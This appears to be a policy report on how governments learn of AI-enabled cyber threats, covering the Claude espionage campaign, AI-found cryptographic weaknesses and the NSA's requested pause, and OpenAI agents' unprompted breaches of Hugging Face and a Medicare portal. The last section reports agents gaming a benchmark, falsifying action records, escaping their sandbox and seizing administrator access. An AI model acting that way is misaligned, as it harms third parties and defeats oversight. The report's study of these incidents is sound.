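Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave more of the timeline under oath on 17 December 2025. According to the hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Graham did not name the authorities or say exactly when Anthropic contacted them, but on these figures they heard no later than about three and a half weeks after the first confirmed attack. The public heard on 13 November, and the committee wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario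 Amodei, on 26 November.

Anthropic had the evidence of misuse and could respond fastest, by closing the accounts. Officials could still help victims or look for the same group elsewhere, but only after the company told them. Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the government. When a congressman asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency could see of such misuse, Graham did not know. The law that protects companies from liability when they share threat data was due to expire the next month.

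### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations can search for in their networks. A specialist who writes as djnn made the same complaint in The Stack, adding that outsiders could verify very little of the account. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. Other organisations still had no indicators to search for.

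Publishing the indicators would not have settled how much of the work Claude did. A server address can show that a group entered a network, but not whether a person or a model chose the commands. Outsiders would need material from Anthropic's logs to determine that. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, asked for prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in. Her objection was the better one, and Klein's reply did not address it. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement a day after publishing it. The original reported a peak of thousands of requests per second, but the attackers had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake mattered because speed was part of the evidence for automation.

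Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from models that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models would give the attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. But Anthropic's 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did. It doesn't measure how often Claude complied or succeeded, and most of the attempted break-ins failed.

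Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic did have an interest in the story, which Graham used in Congress to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Meta, which published open-weight models, had an interest too. These interests are a good reason to want outside verification, but they are weak evidence that the campaign did not happen. AISI's tests have since made it much more plausible that a model could do such work, though the 80 to 90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate.

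### What a developer can see

A developer can see the instructions users send to its model, the model's replies, the commands an agent runs and account details. It may therefore learn of an attack while the attacker is still choosing targets, and it can see failed attempts that the intended victims never notice. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. There may be fewer attackers than accounts, since one group may use many accounts.

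Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. AI agents also did nearly all the work when suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

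This kind of reporting has a good record as strategic warning. In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that other attackers would adopt the techniques. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC later reported began about ten months after that prediction. AISI's hardest range gave far less notice.

A developer often cannot tell an attacker from a security tester, because both ask a model to find flaws. Congressman Seth Magaziner suggested to Graham that any such request should raise an instant flag. That would also flag every honest tester, and real attacks would be lost among the false alarms. Developers instead look for patterns across many requests, which attackers try to break up. Google Cloud describes attackers who use intermediary services and automated registration to get anonymous access to commercial models. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker stole a victim's API key,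 the code that lets a company's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

A developer also cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when an attacker runs it privately, because the instructions never reach the developer, and there is no account to ban. If the attacker rents the computers, the cloud company may notice heavy use but would not normally read the instructions. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the Chinese group because the group had to use Anthropic's systems. If Chinese developers had equally capable models, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

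Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state group had used Claude when it could have built something in private, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that American models were the best available. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, and careful attackers will then have less reason to use a monitored service. If developers report fewer cases, attackers could have moved to models that developers can't monitor, so governments should be slow to treat a fall as good news.

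### How investigators recognise AI in an attack

An investigator who can't see the attacker's instructions to an AI has to infer AI use from what the attacker left behind. The strongest evidence is malware that itself contacts an AI service. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes one example, HONESTCUE, which uses Google's Gemini to write the code for its next stage.

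More often the evidence is circumstantial. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity judged with high confidence that a China-aligned group, UTA0388, was using language models for phishing, which uses deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports up to 26 emails within three days. Volexity also pointed to the variety of the campaigns and to nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. It stressed that no single fact proved the use of AI and that it based its judgement on all of them together.

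OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with public reports on UTA0388 and another group. The email address used to register at least one of these accounts had also reportedly sent phishing messages. An outside judgement that matches a developer's records is much stronger evidence than either alone, but no such match is possible when the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

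Speed is weaker evidence, because hackers have long used ordinary scripts to work quickly. Yet it was central to the British government's case that AI was used in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026. The department took its online services down as a precaution, though payments continued. Prime Minister Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was confirming it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. The government may have had better evidence that it kept private, but what it made public suggests that AI was probably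 used, rather than confirming it.

AI also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. This affects official statistics such as the NCSC's count for January to May 2026, reported in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. An AI agent may also break into a system without anyone having told it to attack, as happened several times in 2026.

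### Official forecasts and the November count

In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and so increase the frequency and intensity of threats. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, gave a more urgent warning in *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

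That sentence described what models would be able to do and gave no date for a rise in attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) made the narrower point that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months.

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported for The Record, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

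Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September. Martin reported that attackers were using frameworks designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to The Straits Times, Burnham told the committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

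The NCSC dated the rise from September, yet experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November. They may have been measuring different things. The experts were looking for a surge in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, while the NCSC said the AI-assisted attacks used no new weaknesses. There may also have been a delay, because victims take time to notice, investigate and report an attack. If so, the government learned of the rise up to two or three months after it began. Either way, the June warning gave organisations about two to five months to prepare, and many of the defences they needed were familiar.

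Burnham's comparison implies that November's total was more than six times the monthly average from May to October. The Straits Times' report does not give the totals or identify who counted the attacks. The count is most likely based on victims' reports to the NCSC, which can rise even if attacks do not. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 AI-assisted attacks happen every month. If victims recognise and report 10 a month from May to October, the six-month total is 60. If publicity then leads them to recognise and report 65 in November, that month's count exceeds the total for the previous six months.

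Publicity could explain the whole increase only if it made reporting more than six times as common, which seems a lot for a few weeks. Anthropic also saw the methods spread in its own records, which do not depend on victims reporting attacks. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown. The true number of attacks could also be well above the count, because many victims cannot tell that AI was used or prefer not to report an attack.

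"AI-assisted" is also a very broad category, covering anything from one phishing email improved with a chatbot to a network break-in by an agent acting alone. As hackers adopt AI for routine work, nearly every attack will qualify, so a count of AI-assisted attacks will show little more than the total number of attacks.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by tracking how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public, because this does not require proof that AI was involved. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited figures from Verizon's 2025 data breach report showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers could begin mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five days. If that five-day median falls, defenders have less time, whatever tools the attackers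 used.

### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a longer forecast published in November 2026, projects the threat to 2028 using classified intelligence and industry, academic and public sources. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published the same month, predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure "within two years". In June, Horne had already described one way this could happen. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency judged that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The agency's annual review, in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), said AI was "highly likely" to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

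In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75% and "highly likely" roughly 80 to 90%. The forecast events are less well defined than these probabilities. By the end of November the prime minister was already calling the attack on the work and pensions department AI-enabled. Whether the attack fulfils the two-year forecast depends on whether a benefits system counts as critical infrastructure, and on how much of the work AI has to do before an attack is "AI-powered".

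The judgement about old technology is more useful to a minister because it identifies the systems at risk and gives a rough date. Old systems are slow to replace, so an organisation that waits for attacks on them to become common will probably start too late.

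## The cryptographic weaknesses reported to the US government in 2026

Encryption is another technology that organisations are slow to replace, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in it. The companies that made the discoveries reported them to the US government, so it did not have to learn of the weaknesses from an attack.

### The discoveries and the public warning

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection, and lets a computer check who issued a piece of software. The most common kinds are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each relies on a mathematical problem that an attacker could solve to break it, but the best publicly known methods would take far too long on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist.

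AI began to contribute publicly to this kind of mathematics in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and find a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

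Later discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not say when they made the discoveries. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, and that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics.

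The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the White House cyber office, the NSA and the US cyber agency CISA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (ONCD, NSA, and CISA). The agencies said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and other sensitive government information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. In its release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

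The two descriptions are compatible if one is about the present and the other about the coming years. The warning was strategic. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were over-reading the advice and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). But the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti said in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) that an official warning of this kind is unusual. Many people took it as a sign of something worse, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

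### How serious the weaknesses are

The companies have said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not said which algorithms are affected, how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, or whether both companies found the same ones.

Outsiders have tried to work out which types of cryptography are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affects RSA and elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may concern a common type of elliptic curve. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from an unnamed source. The Financial Times' sources said the findings did not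 compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and banks. Elliptic curves are therefore the more likely candidate, but the evidence pointing to them is one inference and one anonymous tip.

Schneier's source said the curve was "broken". Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it can be attacked faster than its design is supposed to allow. For example, an attacker who can perform a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to defeat a hypothetical algorithm that requires 2¹²⁸ steps. A discovery that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break the algorithm in this sense, though an attack would still take about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take about two weeks. The public cannot tell where the real findings fall on this scale. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough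 computing power.

Anthropic added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack it describes would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and the joint statement says the research is unrelated to the private findings. NIST reviewed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its standards. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

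### Why a warning about cryptography is different

The maker of a flawed program can usually fix it with an update, but a weakness in an algorithm affects every product that relies on it, and the owners have to change to a different algorithm. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their change forward by several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and older equipment will take longer. Soghoian fears that a rushed change will disable important systems.

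Even replacing an encryption algorithm quickly cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If an organisation finishes the replacement in 2035 and its records must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption must remain unbroken until 2045. Finishing in mid-2027 would bring that date forward to mid-2037. A government therefore needs lead time equal to the time it takes to replace the algorithm plus the time the data must stay secret, which is far longer than it needs for the cyberattacks that AISI tests.

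Governments also have to check that a reported discovery is real. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. Experts may need to check the argument for a subtler speed-up, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof, because the proof may be of the wrong statement. The NSA has many people who can do this, and claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States.

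However, the NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so a weakness that worries its defensive staff could be useful to its eavesdroppers. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

Such a discovery has been kept secret before. In 1974 the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard, later the US government's standard cipher, knew of a powerful general method for attacking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that the team had already known of it. The secret lasted about 16 years, at a time when few people outside governments studied cryptography. A secret would be unlikely to last that long now, when two companies have made discoveries separately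 within months.

### The reported pause

On 3 December The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Two sources told Reuters that Google had also paused its AI cryptography work at the NSA's request, and that this work had nearly stopped in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules for future work. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, companies would limit what their customers could do, and the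 NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

In their joint statement of 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards on internal models could prevent much of the same research as a pause, so the statement does not contradict the news reports. The companies also repeated the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, which may suggest that at least one of them was reluctant to stop.

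The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if it had asked for a pause in cryptography, which is a small part of AI research. Three news organisations describe such a request, though their sources may overlap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm it, but said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions. The NSA probably did ask for a pause, but it is less clear how much pressure it applied or whether every company complied.

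### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but should not slow their work. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that a discovery threatening systems in use may have to stay private while people assess it and prepare defences, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people trust an algorithm because researchers have tried for years to break it without success. Stopping that work, in her view, would leave the weaknesses for someone else to find, because mathematical research is not confined to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

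Soghoian made the point about foreign rivals more bluntly, telling Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

The first argument for the NSA's request is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and a thief might need only a few pages to obtain a mathematical method. Finding more attacks on the old algorithms may also do little for defenders, who already know they should replace those algorithms, but each new attack would help anyone who stole it.

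That argument is good for RSA and elliptic curves but much weaker for the post-quantum standards. If researchers found a serious weakness in those after the world had adopted them, everyone would have to change again, so they should look for it now, while many organisations have yet to switch. Green made a similar point in July, saying there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Reuters' account suggests that the pause covered cryptography research in general, which would be too broad. Even research on the old algorithms has some defensive use, because an organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first. A small, well-guarded team could do that work and publish the priorities without the methods.

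### The process for software flaws

The US government already has the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't yet public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies can then say whether they have an interest in it. A board decides what to do with the flaw, and its members come from across the government, including the intelligence agencies and the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments.

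The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether the maker can fix it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and considers the effects on business and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, normally to the maker so that it can prepare a fix. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. It can also choose an option between secrecy and full disclosure, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

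That last option is close to what the government did on 2 December, and most of the board's questions apply to a mathematical weakness. The likelihood that others will find it is especially important here, because two companies have already made such discoveries. But the process assumes that a product's maker can repair it, and no single update can repair an algorithm used in thousands of products. The government also has less control than usual, because it can keep the weakness secret only if the companies stay quiet too.

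The NSA's role is a bigger difficulty. The charter sends flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which then has to submit them to the board. It also exempts information covered by agreements with outside partners, so a company's confidential report might never go through the normal process. The joint statement does not mention the process. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on these weaknesses and independent cryptographers to receive briefings they can discuss. This would help because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and organisations are more likely to spend money responding to a warning they believe.

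### If the companies had stayed silent

Apart from the companies' reports, the government had few ways to learn of the findings in time. Victims could not have warned the government, because decrypting a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's computers. Incident-reporting laws are poorly suited to a laboratory discovery that has harmed nobody. CAISI's standing agreements to test models might have helped, but only if its testers had asked a model to do the right kind of mathematics.

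The NSA had a better chance. It had spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards, according to the New York Times, and VandeHei writes that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. It might have found the same weaknesses or already known about them. But it would not have learned from its own work alone that two companies had found one too, and that fact makes replacement much more urgent.

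The NSA could have learned from rumours whom to ask, but probably not what was wrong. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. These hints appeared in the weeks before the public warning, when officials had already been talking to the companies for months.

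The government therefore depended heavily on the companies' willingness to report. The companies had good reasons to report, since their own systems rely on the same cryptography and they could not by themselves persuade the whole world to replace it. The NSA's proposed rules could weaken those reasons. A company that reports a discovery might have to stop a research programme, and according to Reuters' sources some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Companies might then report discoveries later or decide not to look for them. Requiring a first look would deal with late reporting by American companies, but it would not make them look for weaknesses or apply to developers abroad.

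## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches by OpenAI agents

Unlike the companies that found weaknesses in cryptography, a developer whose agents misbehave may not know for weeks that there is anything to report. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so. OpenAI's systems recorded both break-ins as they happened, but the company took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack and up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach.

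### The attack on Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts of the July attack appeared on 26 August: a technical report from OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes findings from six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, most of them far too long for a person to read in full. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes. Their counts are therefore estimates, but they are based on the agents' records rather than OpenAI's summary.

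The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. As in AISI's hacking puzzles, an agent proves success by retrieving a flag. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with their cyber safeguards off, and intended each to work alone without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's Zero Energy range. A government that tested only models approaching release would not have tested the research model.

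Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents could install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory, and they began using it to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

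Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, that would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would look for the specified flaw. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others developed ways to falsify the record of their actions.

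The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find material about the test there. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked, which is more plausible, since an impossible task has no solution to steal.

On 10 July an agent found working access credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13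 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including two and a half days inside its systems.

### What OpenAI had seen beforehand

The behaviour behind the attack was almost three months old by then. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- On 20 April, agents stored a file of their own in Artifactory for the first time. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the documents for its task tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, and failed. Four days later another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file.
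- On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
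- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had put Artifactory out of action, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

In a conference talk on 5 August, OpenAI staff had dated the origins slightly later, to 7 May (Fortune, 2026). The table separates the early behaviour from the break-in because people noticed them at very different times.

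| | Behaviour before the break-in | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| First unusual act | 20 April | 11 July |
| First record that could have shown it | 20 April (the stored file) | 11 July (transcripts and the agents' messages) |
| First human notice | About 26 May, at OpenAI (exact date not public) | By 13 July, at Hugging Face; 20 July, at OpenAI |
| First notice to a government | Not public | By 16 July, from Hugging Face (exact date not public) |
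| From first act to human notice | About 36 days | Up to 2 days at Hugging Face; 9 days at OpenAI |
| From first act to government notice | Unknown | Up to 5 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but its report gives no date for telling any government.

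AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister in November that OpenAI had noticed the intrusion only when the victim reported it. This is nearly right about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Its investigation began on 19 July, when its own monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of its incident. OpenAI therefore had its own alert but needed Hugging Face's information to understand what it had found. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the point, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope they had agreed.

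The claim is wrong if it means that OpenAI had noticed nothing. Its staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet about 46 days before the break-in. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before it, and the discovery that agents controlled Artifactory came six days before. Any of these could have been a usable warning if someone had judged that worse was coming. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's existence or significance in early July, though responders had identified it on 27 June. As in Korea in 1950, people had collected the signs, but nobody who could have stopped the tests changed their mind because of them.

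OpenAI has since extended its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning during training and tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, so the system may give less warning of a new kind of misbehaviour. A change to the procedure may help as much, because on 27 June the alert worked but the people who investigated it let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

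### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach involved a single agent and did much less damage, but people outside OpenAI took far longer to learn of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

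OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had needed no account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

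| | Date (2026, Australian time) | Delay since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First unusual act: the agent breaks in | 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | |
| First record that could have shown it: OpenAI's record of the run | 19 June (inferred from OpenAI's later review) | None |
| First human notice: OpenAI's security team documents the breach | By 12 August (exact date not public) | Up to 54 days |
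| First notice to a government: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | About 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears | About 19 September | About 8 days |

The Australian government received its first notice 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it after about 92 days. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, OpenAI had not yet told the government that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites five weeks earlier.

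The first delay occurred because nobody had looked at the record. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An automated search that wrongly flagged one in a million harmless runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. Some delay in finding one bad run in June is understandable, particularly if OpenAI began looking only after the Hugging Face attack.

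The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. During that time OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face breach, which does not mention Medicare. In July, OpenAI had taken about a day to tell JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw that had given its agents administrator control. Telling Services Australia quickly would have been useful even though the agent had done little harm, because anyone else who discovered the flaw could have broken in the same way until the agency fixed it.

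OpenAI also delivered the news poorly. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public report flaws. Services Australia's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox and treated it as a report of a possible flaw, which they confirmed on 15 September. The email said that an OpenAI model had got into the server, but it was not a warning in Grabo's sense because it looked like a routine bug report.

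### The Australian response

Albanese announced the Medicare breach in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly. According to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, it was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further incidents (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

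The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the incident with Services Australia and the government's security and AI bodies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government. Government procedures worked for malicious attacks, but officials were unsure how new this incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review recommended closer information-sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who also had to wait nine days.

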